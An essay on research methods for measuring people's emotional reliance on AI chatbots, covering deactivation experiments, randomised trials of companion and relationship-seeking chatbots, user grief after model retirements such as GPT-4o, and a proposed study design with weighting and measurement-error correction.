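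In the study by Bouchan and colleagues, the odds of answering a prompt were 23% lower at weekends than on weekdays and 19% lower in the evening than in the morning. Lonely people may turn to chatbots at exactly these times, which would make missed prompts a bigger problem. But people answered event-based prompts more often than random ones. A prompt that appears as someone closes a chat might also get more answers, because the phone is already in their hand.

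People also get tired of answering. If reporting a chat leads to five more questions, some participants will learn to say they had none. Researchers can remove this incentive by asking just as many questions about something else when participants report no chat.

### Answers that the study itself changes

Being asked about a habit can change it. A woman who is asked every evening why she confided in a chatbot may start calling a friend instead, or may begin to think of herself as dependent. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) guarded against a related problem by asking for participants' chat data only at the end, because people might have talked to the chatbot differently if they had known someone would read it. With logs from before and during a study, researchers can check whether use changed when the prompts began. They can also send frequent prompts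 to one random group and occasional prompts to another, and compare the groups.

Some people don't answer the question they were asked. Someone who feels calm when a prompt arrives may report the anger of an hour ago because it seems more relevant. In a small study by Stone and colleagues, 68% of participants with minimal training said they had focused on the moment before the prompt, compared with 98% of those with more training. Explaining the questions properly at the start is therefore one of the easiest improvements a researcher can make.

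Even well-trained participants have to decide what counts as "very lonely", and they may compare the present with their own usual state. Stone and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which some groups received more painful pressure than others but gave the same average ratings, because people judged each stimulus against the others they had felt. If lonely people do this too, someone who is lonely every day may choose the middle of the scale on an ordinary evening, just as a sociable person would. Each person's ratings would still distinguish their good days from their bad ones, but the difference in ratings between the two people would shrink, and b2 would be too small.

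Self-image affects momentary answers as well. A man who would say in an annual survey that he uses a companion app "out of curiosity" can give the same answer at midnight, two minutes after closing it. If he has also donated his usage log, researchers can at least check how often he uses the app at that hour. Use on nine of the past ten nights could give them some reason to doubt his answer.

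## Observing what happens when access is removed or added

People who still have their chatbot can only predict how they would feel without it. When access changes, researchers can look for distress, see what people do instead and record whether they return to the chatbot when they can. A woman who confided in her chatbot every night might lie awake during her first week without it, call her sister or download another app, and the log of her earlier use would not show which she would do.

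Returning to the AI is the weakest of these signs, because people also return to things that are merely convenient. It is stronger evidence when they give something up to return, such as a payment for staying away.

Researchers can also give chatbots to people who have hardly used them, to test whether exposure creates reliance. If they randomly assign who gains or loses access, they can attribute later differences between the groups to that change.

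### Two weeks without AI

In the deactivation experiment, which ran from May to July 2026, Zhao and colleagues asked 625 US ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, 306 of them for 14 days and 319 for one day. The team paid both groups to go without AI, hoping to keep people from dropping out when they learned their assignment and from giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI services, and the team checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. These checks could still have missed someone using Gemini on a phone. Participants completed five surveys during the experiment, plus eleven short daily ones about their mood, how many people they interacted with, and how long they spent socialising and working.

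| Outcome | Effect of the 14-day break (standard deviations) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Social interactions per day (daily reports) | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising (daily reports) | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working (daily reports) | −0.05 | 0.576 |

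The effect on loneliness was small. If loneliness follows a bell curve, the average person in the 14-day group ended up less lonely than about 54% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. But the gaps in daily interactions and time spent socialising both widened over time, so a longer break might have had a larger effect.

Participants' emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly. If most of them had relied on AI emotionally, two weeks without it should have made them feel worse. But a minority could have been distressed without changing the average much. If one person in twenty had felt a standard deviation worse and nobody else had changed, the average would have shifted by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the team had recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3.

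When the researchers asked people in the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, about 42% of the answers described an improvement, and about as many described little or no change. In 8% of answers, people said they had turned to others for something they would normally have asked AI for, such as a recipe or ideas for work. Asking a relative for a recipe can easily lead to a longer conversation. Another 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions.

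Most of what people replaced was probably practical help, their main use for AI. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The experiment is therefore good evidence that everyday AI use can displace human company, but a weak test of emotional reliance. Someone who talks to a chatbot because they have little human company might well become lonelier without it.

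Loneliness fell further among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but the effect did not depend on how much time people said they spent with AI each day. The team suggests that AI may have become a larger part of long-standing users' routines. Errors in people's estimates of their daily use could also have hidden a link between that use and the fall in loneliness.

### Who took part and who stayed

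Everyone in the experiment had agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week. In the hypothetical price survey described earlier, roughly a quarter of users would have refused that rate for a month. Some people who refuse such an offer need AI for work worth more than $40, but others may be unable to face losing a chatbot's company. The experiment excluded both groups. It also excluded anyone whose main assistant was not ChatGPT, which probably ruled out many people devoted to a companion app. Its results therefore can't show how the most reliant users would cope.

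By the end of the two weeks, 26% of the control group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, perhaps because the longer break paid an $80 bonus and the shorter one only $5.71. If the extra people who dropped out of the control group were becoming less lonely, perhaps because they were busy with friends, losing them would make the control group look lonelier than it was. But to produce the whole difference of 0.10, those extra dropouts would have had to finish about three-quarters of a standard deviation less lonely than the control participants who stayed, after adjusting for how lonely each person was at the start. The team also reweighted the data to account for drop-out and got similar results, so drop-out is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

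Of the people who finished, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the control group fully complied with the rules. The main analysis kept rule-breakers in their assigned groups, which preserves the benefit of randomisation but probably understates the effect of a complete break. Forty-nine people in the 14-day group used AI even though it could cost them $80. Some may have badly wanted its company, but others may have needed it for a task such as finishing a report.

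Participants also knew they were giving up AI, and some may have expected this to make them more sociable. Enthusiasm for a digital detox might have improved their answers about loneliness, but it would probably also have improved their answers about mood, which did not change significantly. Enthusiasm alone is therefore not a convincing explanation.

### Reported and logged use after the break

Two weeks after the experiment ended, people from the 14-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the control group (−0.43, p < 0.001). In ChatGPT usage logs, the difference was only −0.11, which could easily be chance (p = 0.80). These two results don't contradict each other, so they don't establish that people only thought they had cut down.

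The survey answers and the logs come from different sets of people. Of the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey, 326 shared their logs. Someone who had almost stopped using ChatGPT might have seen little point in sharing a log, or might have closed the account. Participants also reported their use of AI, while the logs covered only ChatGPT, so a person who gave up Claude and Gemini but kept ChatGPT would have cut down on AI with no change in the log.

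The logged result is also very imprecise. A coefficient of −0.11 with a p-value of 0.80 implies a standard error of about 0.45 and a 95% range from about −1.0 to +0.8, which includes −0.43. The team put the logged times on a logarithmic scale before comparing the groups, so the two coefficients may not be in the same units. If the team used natural logarithms, the range runs from 63% less time on ChatGPT than the control group to slightly more than twice as much.

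Misreporting may still have contributed, because a person who has just accepted $80 to give up AI for two weeks may be reluctant to admit going straight back to it. According to their logs, people in the 14-day group did spend 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT in the two weeks after the break than in the two weeks before the experiment, but the control group's use may have fallen too.

Loneliness was still 0.16 standard deviations lower in the 14-day group at follow-up. Neither the reports nor the logs showed clear evidence of a rebound, in which people use AI more than before to make up for the time they went without it. A rebound would have suggested that they had been craving it.

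### Whether exposure creates dependence

Three randomised trials have added chatbot conversations to people's days. Fang and colleagues ran a 28-day trial, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, whose results on stated preferences appear in an earlier section. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that tried to form a relationship with the user. The third, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared the companion app Replika with word games such as Wordle.

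| Trial | Participants | Length and daily task | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 US adults | 28 days, at least 5 minutes a day | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; personal, non-personal or open-ended topics |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | Four weeks, 5–10 minutes every weekday | How strongly the chatbot sought a relationship; emotional topics or UK politics; memory of earlier chats or none |
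| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183 adults | 21 days, at least 10 minutes a day | Replika or word games |

Participants in the 28-day trial were not very dependent when first measured, after a week of using the chatbot. Their average score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. They then used it for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum. A month of such light use may be too little to make many people dependent.

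Fang and colleagues thought a humanlike voice might affect dependence. After they adjusted for time spent, people who used the neutral voice scored 0.07 lower on dependence than people who typed, and people who used the engaging voice scored 0.11 lower. But this adjustment undoes some of the benefit of randomisation, because the voices also affected how much time people spent. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Someone who spent five minutes a day was a fairly heavy user in the text group but a fairly light one in the engaging-voice group, and the adjusted figures compare these two users. They also leave out any dependence that the voice caused by keeping people talking longer.

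In the trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up more emotionally dependent on it (coefficient 0.10, p below 0.0001). They were also lonelier and socialised less. Although the researchers randomised voice and topic, participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum. Someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot will probably talk to it for longer, which would produce the same correlation even if the extra time did no harm. Adjusting for dependence at the start doesn't solve this, because a break-up in the second week could increase both dependence and time with the chatbot. To find out whether time itself creates dependence, researchers would have to assign some people to five minutes a day and others to, say, forty.

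The link between time and dependence was also stronger when people were assigned non-personal topics than when they could talk about anything, which is odd if long conversations create dependence through intimacy. The dependence scale covers feeling a need for the chatbot as well as distress at separation, so some heavy users may have come to need it for information.

Finally, the trial had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising fell slightly across all the groups over the month, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

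### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Kirk and colleagues randomised the chatbot's behaviour more finely. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The team trained an extra list, called a steering vector, that shifts these numbers towards humour, simulated emotion, self-disclosure and interest in the user. If h is the model's original list and v is the steering vector, the altered list is

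h′ = h + λv,

where λ sets the strength. The team made five versions of an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-70B, with λ running from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely friendly). This let them vary warmth in steps, as a drug trial varies the dose.

Every week, participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended, as a measure of separation distress. On a scale from 0 to 100, those with a relationship-seeking chatbot scored 6 points higher on average than those with a relationship-avoiding one. Because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, the difference is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can affect how much people mind its absence.

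The difference in enjoyment, however, shrank over time. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired a little of the relationship-seeking chatbots and grown to like the relationship-avoiding ones more. Both enjoyment and separation distress were highest with a moderately friendly version and lower with the friendliest.

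Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which addiction researchers describe in people who keep seeking something they enjoy less and less. They report that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Based on their odds ratio, the share was roughly 25% with relationship-seeking chatbots and 21% with relationship-avoiding ones, so most of these people would probably have shown the pattern with either kind.

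The timing also makes "wanting" hard to interpret. Separation distress rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Someone who had grown slightly bored but felt sad that the study was ending would count among the 23%. Distress at impending loss is some evidence of attachment, but a late rise in sadness is different from a craving that builds over a month.

People who used a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month showed no measurable difference in emotional or social health from people who used a relationship-avoiding one. Those who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But their emotional health was about the same as that of people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the conversations may have failed to help rather than done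 harm. This comparison is weaker because the team did not randomise people between the two studies.

### Whether people carry on afterwards

At the end of the month, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. This small choice matched what people had said about their feelings. Those who said goodbye averaged 66 on separation distress, compared with 36 for the rest.

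Many people say goodbye out of politeness, so Kirk and colleagues compared this result with the group who had only one conversation. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month. Doubling the odds less than doubles the share, so if 44% said goodbye after a month, roughly 28% did so after a single conversation. Much of the 44% may therefore reflect manners or curiosity.

People who had talked to relationship-seeking chatbots also expressed more interest in future AI companionship, by about 6 points out of 100. But people often don't act on their intentions, and a trial that ends when participants say goodbye to the chatbot can't show who looked for a companion app afterwards.

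Four weeks after the Replika trial ended, 65 people from each group reported whether they had carried on with their daily task. In the word-game group, 62% had kept playing for at least a few days after the trial, while only 22% of the Replika group had kept chatting. At the follow-up, 40% of the word-game group were still playing and 9% of the Replika group were still using Replika. Replika also did not significantly change people's loneliness or social health during the three-week trial.

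This is useful evidence against the idea that most people who try a companion chatbot get hooked. It doesn't show that word games create more emotional reliance, because a habit can be strong without being emotional. A woman may do the crossword every morning and barely care if the newspaper drops it. The participants also hadn't sought out a companion chatbot, and the researchers had asked them not to tell it anything sensitive, which may have kept the conversations superficial.

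A trial this small could also miss a rare outcome. If 2% of new users became strongly reliant on Replika, there would be about a one in four chance that a group of 65 included none of them. Six people in the Replika group were still chatting after four weeks, and the survey can't show whether any of them would have minded stopping.

### When a company changes or closes a chatbot

People long attached to an AI companion are the hardest to study by experiment, since taking the companion away could hurt them. Companies sometimes remove or restrict companions anyway. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Eleven removed a service, character or model altogether. Others kept the companion but restricted how people could use it. Chai, for example, experimentally limited users' visible chat history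 to the past 14 days.

When the companion app Soulmate announced it was closing, the researcher Jaime Banks obtained ethics approval within about a day and asked users on an online forum to describe their experiences. Dozens replied, and Banks told Scientific American that many expressed deep grief. They knew the chatbot was not a person but said their feelings were real. Do and colleagues add that most of Banks's participants tried to preserve the relationship by recreating the companion on another platform. This shows that they wanted the same companion and not just somebody to talk to.

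Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 left the companion available but changed what it would do. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), users perceived a break in their companion's identity, and this perception predicted mourning. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that the responses of people in AI companion communities to a companion's ending depended on who or what they thought was behind it, whether they believed it was final and how human they considered the companion.

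Disappointment and grief can be hard to tell apart in an angry post. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which Replika users predicted how they would feel if they lost their companion or other things they were fond of. They expected to be about as disappointed to lose the companion as a favourite app, brand or car, but to mourn it more. Only losing a pet would make them mourn more. Answers to hypothetical questions can be unreliable, but these suggest that surveys taken after a disruption should measure disappointment and grief separately.

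### Counting grief on a forum

Boles reports that the share of negative posts on a Replika forum rose from 13% to 38% after the 2023 update. On a ChatGPT forum, it rose from 20% to 33% after OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-5, in August 2025. The larger rise for Replika may reflect closer relationships, but it may also be partly because Replika's update came without warning, whereas OpenAI had advertised its update in advance.

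A rise like this can happen even if none of a forum's regular contributors feel worse. Suppose a forum normally gets 100 posts a day, 13 of them negative. An update then prompts 40 more angry posts in a day from people who rarely post. Negative posts now make up 53 of 140, or 38%. The 40 posts are evidence that some users are upset, but the share rose from 13% to 38% because people who rarely post decided to.

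Percentages of posts can also sound alarming or reassuring depending on which posts researchers count. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that mental-health posts rose fivefold after the Replika update, from 0.13% to 0.65% of the forum, or about one post in 150. Boles reports that about 20% of Replika posts expressing attachment-related loss also mentioned mental health. The second figure is much larger because it is a percentage of only the posts expressing that loss, rather than of the whole forum.

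Do and colleagues looked for a pattern across 19 disruptions, using about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider changes in mood online. At the start of an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%, although the result for suicidal thoughts was also consistent with no change. These increases are modest. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the figure to 1.11%. The extra stress eased over the following days.

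Events that took away a way of relating to the companion had worse immediate effects than those that only made it less convenient or pleasant. The odds of suicidal expression rose about 46% more, and the odds of loneliness about 35% more. Loneliness also rose more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations. These estimates are rough because they compare only 19 events, but the pattern fits emotional reliance better than a general dislike of updates.

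The labels may exaggerate some of the distress. The classifiers for suicidal thoughts and other symptoms, trained on mental-health forums, rely on words and short phrases. A post about a deleted character, such as "they killed her and I can't get her back", could resemble posts by people in danger. Do and colleagues also generally included a disruption only if it had provoked a documented backlash or cut off access completely, so their average describes the effect of disruptions that people noticed, not of a typical software update.

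### GPT-4o and the people who did not post

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. After protests, it restored the model within days, then retired it on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Users could still talk to other models throughout, so the removal came close to the test suggested earlier, in which only people attached to one particular AI should reject a comparable substitute.

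But people may also reject a substitute for practical reasons. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described practical dependence, including 6% that did both. One user called GPT-4o a partner in their creative business and said losing it was a blow to the business. Such a person may have spent months learning to get good work out of the model.

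Much of the protest was about OpenAI's conduct. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts discussed people's relationships with GPT-4o, whether its replacements were adequate, and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable. Someone can be furious about losing a model they paid for without grieving it.

The posts that Lai studied came from 381 accounts, an average of nearly four posts each, so 27% of posts may not represent 27% of the people posting. Lai also points out that people write for an audience and may exaggerate their grief for effect. They had a good reason to, since the first wave of protest brought GPT-4o back. This doesn't make the grief insincere, but it makes a post a poor measure of its strength.

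Public grief can show what people miss and how they try to replace it, but not how common such distress is. Some users hardly noticed that GPT-4o had gone. Others may have missed it badly but been too embarrassed to say so, or had no interest in joining a campaign. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that model updates and loss accounted for only about 17% of discussion, even in a forum devoted to AI partners.

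Company records can show how many people were still using a model when it was removed, but not how they felt about it. When OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement of GPT-4o, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) cites the same figure in a Fortune article about users "revolting" against the decision. If the percentage is of the more than 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly, it represents about 800,000 people. Some of them probably just preferred GPT-4o for writing stories. The figure also excludes anyone who grieved for the model in August but had settled for a newer one by January, and anyone who had left ChatGPT because of the loss.

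## Designing a study that combines the measures

A usage log can show that a woman opened a chatbot at midnight, and a survey the next morning can show that she had been crying. Neither shows that she would have felt worse without the chatbot. To find that out, researchers have to collect several kinds of evidence from the same people. Because this is expensive, they should plan the whole study around one claim.

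### Six steps, in order

1. Write the claim in one sentence that gives the people, the comparison and the period. The example here is: "US adults who regularly turn to chatbots when upset feel worse during a week without AI than they would have felt with it."
2. Name the component of reliance it concerns. Here that is distress when AI is unavailable, among people chosen because they turn to AI when upset. A claim about lost human contact would need different measures.
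3. Choose one measure of behaviour and one of feeling. In the example, these are how often a logged chat follows an upsetting moment, and how distressed people say they are on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Link the two measures for the same people, so that nobody has to guess whether those who say they need AI are the ones who use it.
5. Add a real choice, a short interruption or both.
6. Register in advance how disagreement between the measures will be read, by posting a dated plan where others can see it.

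The behaviour measure requires linking survey prompts to usage logs, because the prompts record when someone was upset and the logs record what they did next. Suppose a man reports eight upsetting moments in a week and opened a chatbot within two hours of six of them. That is 75%, but it is little evidence of emotional reliance if he also opens one in 70% of other two-hour periods. A programmer who uses AI all day would score close to 100% on both. Researchers should therefore compare the rate after upsetting moments with the same person's usual rate at that time of day.

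### Finding enough people who rely on AI

Suppose 1% of weekly chatbot users are strongly reliant, meaning they turn to AI after most upsetting moments and think nothing else would have worked nearly as well. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, though it could easily contain five or 15 by chance. If half of the ten gave up AI for a week, the researchers would be comparing two groups of five people.

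A short screening survey of 10,000 weekly users solves much of this problem. Researchers sort respondents into groups by their answers, then recruit far more heavily from the groups where reliance is likely. The figures below are invented and give an overall prevalence of 1%.

| Group in the screening survey | People surveyed | Strongly reliant | Recruited to the linked sample | Strongly reliant people expected in it | Weight |
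|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular emotional users | 1,000 | 80 | 300 | 24 | 3.33 |
| Other heavy users | 1,500 | 15 | 150 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 7,500 | 5 | 150 | 0.1 | 50 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **100** | **600** | **about 26** | |

A random 600 would contain about six strongly reliant people, so this sample contains more than four times as many.

The study needs a separate group of people who use AI for emotional support, because some of them use it only occasionally. A sample chosen for heavy use, like the one Phang and colleagues studied, would miss someone who opens a chatbot twice a week, both times after a panic attack.

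The screening questions shouldn't reveal that the study is about dependence, or people may become defensive. For a similar reason, Cheng and colleagues mentioned only benefits when they asked people about their use of AI for personal questions.

Even a small share of careless answers can distort the results when few people are strongly reliant. In their TikTok survey, Yang and colleagues checked for 11 implausible combinations of answers, such as being both under 25 and widowed, and found at least one in 0.9% of respondents. A few of those people may have been young widows. But if 0.9% of 10,000 people answered at random, those 90 people would nearly match the 100 who are strongly reliant. Repeating the main screening questions a week later, before anyone joins the linked sample, would screen out many of the random responders.

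Recruiting 300 of the 1,000 emotional users is ambitious. Yang and colleagues obtained usable logs from 7% of the people they surveyed, and the Character.AI study by Zhang and colleagues obtained chats from 21%. Cheng and colleagues invited 139 people to donate, and 52 did (37%). *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) analyses chats from the survey with the highest rate, in which 167 of 303 Replika and Character.AI users agreed to donate. Of those, 37 sent only screenshots, which left 130 (43%). The people counted in these rates did not also have to go a week without AI. The researchers would need to pay well, help people export their data and be ready to screen more than 10,000 people if too few agree.

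### Returning to the population

The linked sample deliberately looks nothing like chatbot users in general. About 26 of its 600 members are strongly reliant, or 4.3%, and a headline based on that figure would make reliance look four times as common as it is. To correct for this, researchers give each person a weight,

w = people in the group ÷ people recruited from it.

Each regular emotional user stands for 1,000 / 300, or 3.33 people, and each person in the "everyone else" group stands for 50. The weighted estimate is then

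(24 × 3.33 + 1.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 50) / 10,000 = 1%.

About nine times in ten, the 150 people from the last group would include nobody who is strongly reliant. If they did include one, that person would raise the estimate by half a percentage point. Across all three groups, the estimate would usually fall between about 0.5% and 1.5%. A random sample of 600 would be less precise, with a margin of about 0.8 points either way. Sampling by group therefore helps, but by less than readers might expect from the number of extra reliant people it includes.

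Over-sampling also makes some estimates less precise. For something that varies about equally within all three groups, such as hours of sleep, the weighted sample of 600 is about as precise as a random sample of 254. Researchers who mainly want to describe the average user should not over-sample this heavily.

Weighting corrects for how researchers selected people, but it doesn't automatically correct for who agrees to take part. If the most reliant people in the first group decline to donate their chats, those who join will represent them poorly. Researchers can reduce this problem by using the screening answers, which they have for everyone, to give more weight to participants who resemble the people who declined. The weighted results also describe only the kind of people who answered the screening survey. If all 10,000 came from a website that pays research participants, they may be more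 comfortable with technology than other chatbot users.

### Two weeks of prompts and one week without AI

The 600 participants answer short survey prompts for 14 days. They use AI as usual for the first seven days, which provides a baseline for each person. Researchers then use a price list and a randomised pause to find out what changes when participants go without AI.

On the seventh evening, participants choose between keeping AI and giving it up for a week in return for a payment. They make this choice for payments of $10, $25, $50, $100 and $200. A computer draws one of the five choices for each person, and the researchers carry it out. If they did this for only one respondent in a hundred, as Aral and colleagues did, only six people could end up having to give up AI.

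If all five rows were equally likely, the computer would draw a row that many of the people who valued AI most had refused. It could instead draw the $200 row 80% of the time and each of the other four 5% of the time. People would still do best by answering honestly, because any row could be drawn. But the design is expensive. If 90% of people accept $200, that row alone would cost about $86,000.

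This only works if participants understand the rules. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people bid for a weekly subscription to AI models. The researchers explained why bidding honestly was in the participants' interest, then tested their understanding with questions about two invented bidders. A similar test before the price list would show which answers to distrust.

Everyone who accepts their row gives up AI for a week. A second draw assigns half of them to stop on day eight and the other half on day 15. During the second week of prompts, researchers compare people who have stopped with people who haven't yet. Both groups have agreed to the same kind of offer and will receive the same payments, so differences in money or willingness are unlikely to explain a difference in distress. Researchers should run the draw separately within each screening group, so that emotional users are split evenly. Zhao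 and colleagues similarly balanced the groups in their deactivation experiment on intensity of use and account age.

The main weakness of this arrangement is that people in the waiting group know they will soon lose access to AI. Some may already feel uneasy, which would hide part of the effect. Others may rush to finish work with it. A control group that never stops would avoid this, but its members would have less reason to stay in the study and would not receive the payment.

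Even a clear difference in distress between the groups could reflect practical dependence, since a student who can't use AI for an essay that is due would also be upset. Each evening, both groups therefore also answer: "Was there a moment today when you wanted to use AI but couldn't or didn't? What for?" If distress rises mainly on days when people wanted company or comfort, practical dependence becomes a less likely explanation.

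Participants export their logs after the third week, from every AI service they used. A phone's screen time record can reveal an app that someone forgot to mention. Researchers should help participants with exporting, because Yang and colleagues had to turn away 32 people whose files were in the wrong format and 48 whose histories were too short. They should also wait until the end of the study to show participants a summary of their own use, because after seeing one, 19 of Cheng's 52 participants said they intended to hand fewer judgments to AI.

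### How large an effect the pause could detect

A power calculation estimates how large an effect has to be for a study to have a good chance of finding it. For two groups of n people each, the smallest effect that a study would detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% threshold, is about

d = 2.8 × √(2 × (1 − r²) / n),

in standard deviations. Here r is the correlation between people's distress in the first and second weeks. If people who were distressed in the first week tend to be distressed in the second, researchers can use the baseline to remove much of the difference between people that has nothing to do with the pause.

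Suppose that 480 of the 600 accept their row and finish the study, including 240 regular emotional users and 20 strongly reliant people.

| People compared | Number in each group | Smallest effect without a baseline | Smallest effect if r is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who finishes | 240 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Regular emotional users | 120 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Strongly reliant people | 10 | 1.25 | 0.89 |

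The claim concerns regular emotional users, so the second row matters most. An effect of 0.26 is modest. If distress follows a bell curve, the average person in the pause group would be more distressed than about 60% of the waiting group.

The last row shows that even this design is too small to study strongly reliant people separately, unless losing AI has a very large effect on them. To detect an effect of 0.5 among them with the same baseline, a study would need about 32 of them in each group, which would mean screening more than 30,000 people. The first row applies only to this lopsided sample. Weighting the sample to represent all chatbot users would raise the smallest detectable average effect from 0.18 to about 0.28.

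### Using the logs to correct the survey

The linked sample can also make the answers of the other 9,400 people more useful. Suppose that in the full survey, loneliness rises by 0.05 points for each extra hour a day that people say they spend with chatbots. In the linked sample, after weighting, logged use rises by only 0.4 hours for each reported hour. Two people whose reports differ by an hour therefore differ by 24 minutes of actual use on average. If those 24 minutes go with 0.05 points of loneliness, a full hour goes with

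0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125 points.

Statisticians call this method regression calibration, and the people with both kinds of data form a validation subsample. The method assumes that misreporting is unrelated to the outcome, so lonely people must not report more or less use than others who use chatbots the same amount.

The correction makes the slope larger but doesn't strengthen the evidence for a link. If chance could explain the 0.05, it could also explain the 0.125. The 0.4 is uncertain too. If the true figure could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, the corrected slope could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.17, even if the 0.05 were exactly right. Standard software ignores this extra uncertainty, according to *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (Boe, Shaw and colleagues, 2022), which recommends repeating both steps of the analysis on at least 1,000 random resamples of the data to see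 how much the result varies.

Boe and colleagues also warn against adjusting for different background variables in the two steps. In their example, they used dietary supplements to help estimate people's potassium intake, then left supplements out when relating that intake to high blood pressure. The estimated reduction in the odds of high blood pressure for a 20% rise in potassium shrank from 24% to 10%. A chatbot study that uses age to predict logged hours should therefore also adjust for age when it relates those hours to loneliness.

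### When misreporting is related to the outcome

If lonely people exaggerate how much they use chatbots, the correction can enlarge a false link between loneliness and use, as in the earlier example with correlations. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* (Nab, van Smeden and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example, in which waist measurements stood in for scans of deep abdominal fat. With scans for everyone, one standard deviation more fat went with 27% higher insulin resistance. Waist measurements alone gave 30%, but the standard correction raised the estimate to 67%, probably because a waist measurement also picks up fat under the skin, which has its own link with insulin resistance.

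Reported AI use may well have a similar problem. Boyle and colleagues cite research in which people with depressed mood had larger gaps between their reported and logged social media time. The phone study of adolescents by Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, offers similar evidence.

Researchers can test for this in the linked sample by predicting loneliness from logged and reported use together. If people who report more use are lonelier than others with the same logged use, misreporting is related to loneliness and dividing by 0.4 is wrong. With 600 people, the test could miss a weak relationship, so finding a clear relationship would be more informative than finding none.

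The simplest remedy is to drop the reports and analyse only the logs of the linked sample. The weights are essential because researchers chose these people partly by what they reported. When Nab and colleagues analysed scans from a random 40% of their participants, they got 26%, close to the right answer. When they chose people by waist size and did not weight the results, they got 20% or 18%.

Two other methods keep the larger survey. One treats the 9,400 absent logs as missing data, an approach described in *Measurement error as a missing data problem* (2019). Researchers fill in several plausible values for each person's logged use, based on patterns in the linked sample, and combine the results. They have to account for loneliness as well as reported use when filling in the values, or they will repeat the mistake.

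*A general, simple, robust method to account for measurement error* (2021) starts with the slope for logged use in the linked sample and uses the full survey to make that estimate more precise. Suppose the slope for *reported* use is 0.07 in the weighted linked sample but 0.05 in the full survey. The linked sample has probably overstated that slope by chance, and may have overstated the slope for logged use too. Researchers therefore lower the slope for logged use by an amount that depends on how strongly the two estimates are correlated. Neither method helps if people who donate logs misreport differently from people who don't.

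### When words and behaviour disagree

After the first week, researchers can sort participants by stated reliance (how distressed they expect to be if they couldn't use AI for personal worries) and behavioural reliance (how much more often than usual they open a chatbot after something upsets them). The cut-offs for "high" and "low" belong in the registered plan, because researchers who have already seen the data can adjust them until the groups look convincing.

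| Stated reliance | Behavioural reliance | Possible reading | Rival reading | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The person relies on AI emotionally | AI is a habit that something else could replace | Does distress rise during the pause, and how well do the alternatives work? |
| High | Low | The person exaggerates or is just enthusiastic | The log lacks an app, or the person needs AI only in rare crises | Look for missing apps, then continue the prompts for several months |
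| Low | High | The person hides reliance or doesn't notice it | AI is convenient, and easy to do without | Does distress rise during the pause despite the forecast? |
| Low | Low | The person does not rely on AI emotionally | Nothing very upsetting happened that week, or the person left chats out | Repeat the measures after a serious upset, and ask privately about missing chats |

People with low stated but high behavioural reliance are the hardest to interpret. They may be in denial, since participants in Cheng's study understated how often they asked AI to decide things for them. But they may also use AI because it is convenient. A man might open a chatbot after every bad meeting because his phone is in his hand, and be just as happy to complain to his wife when he gets home.

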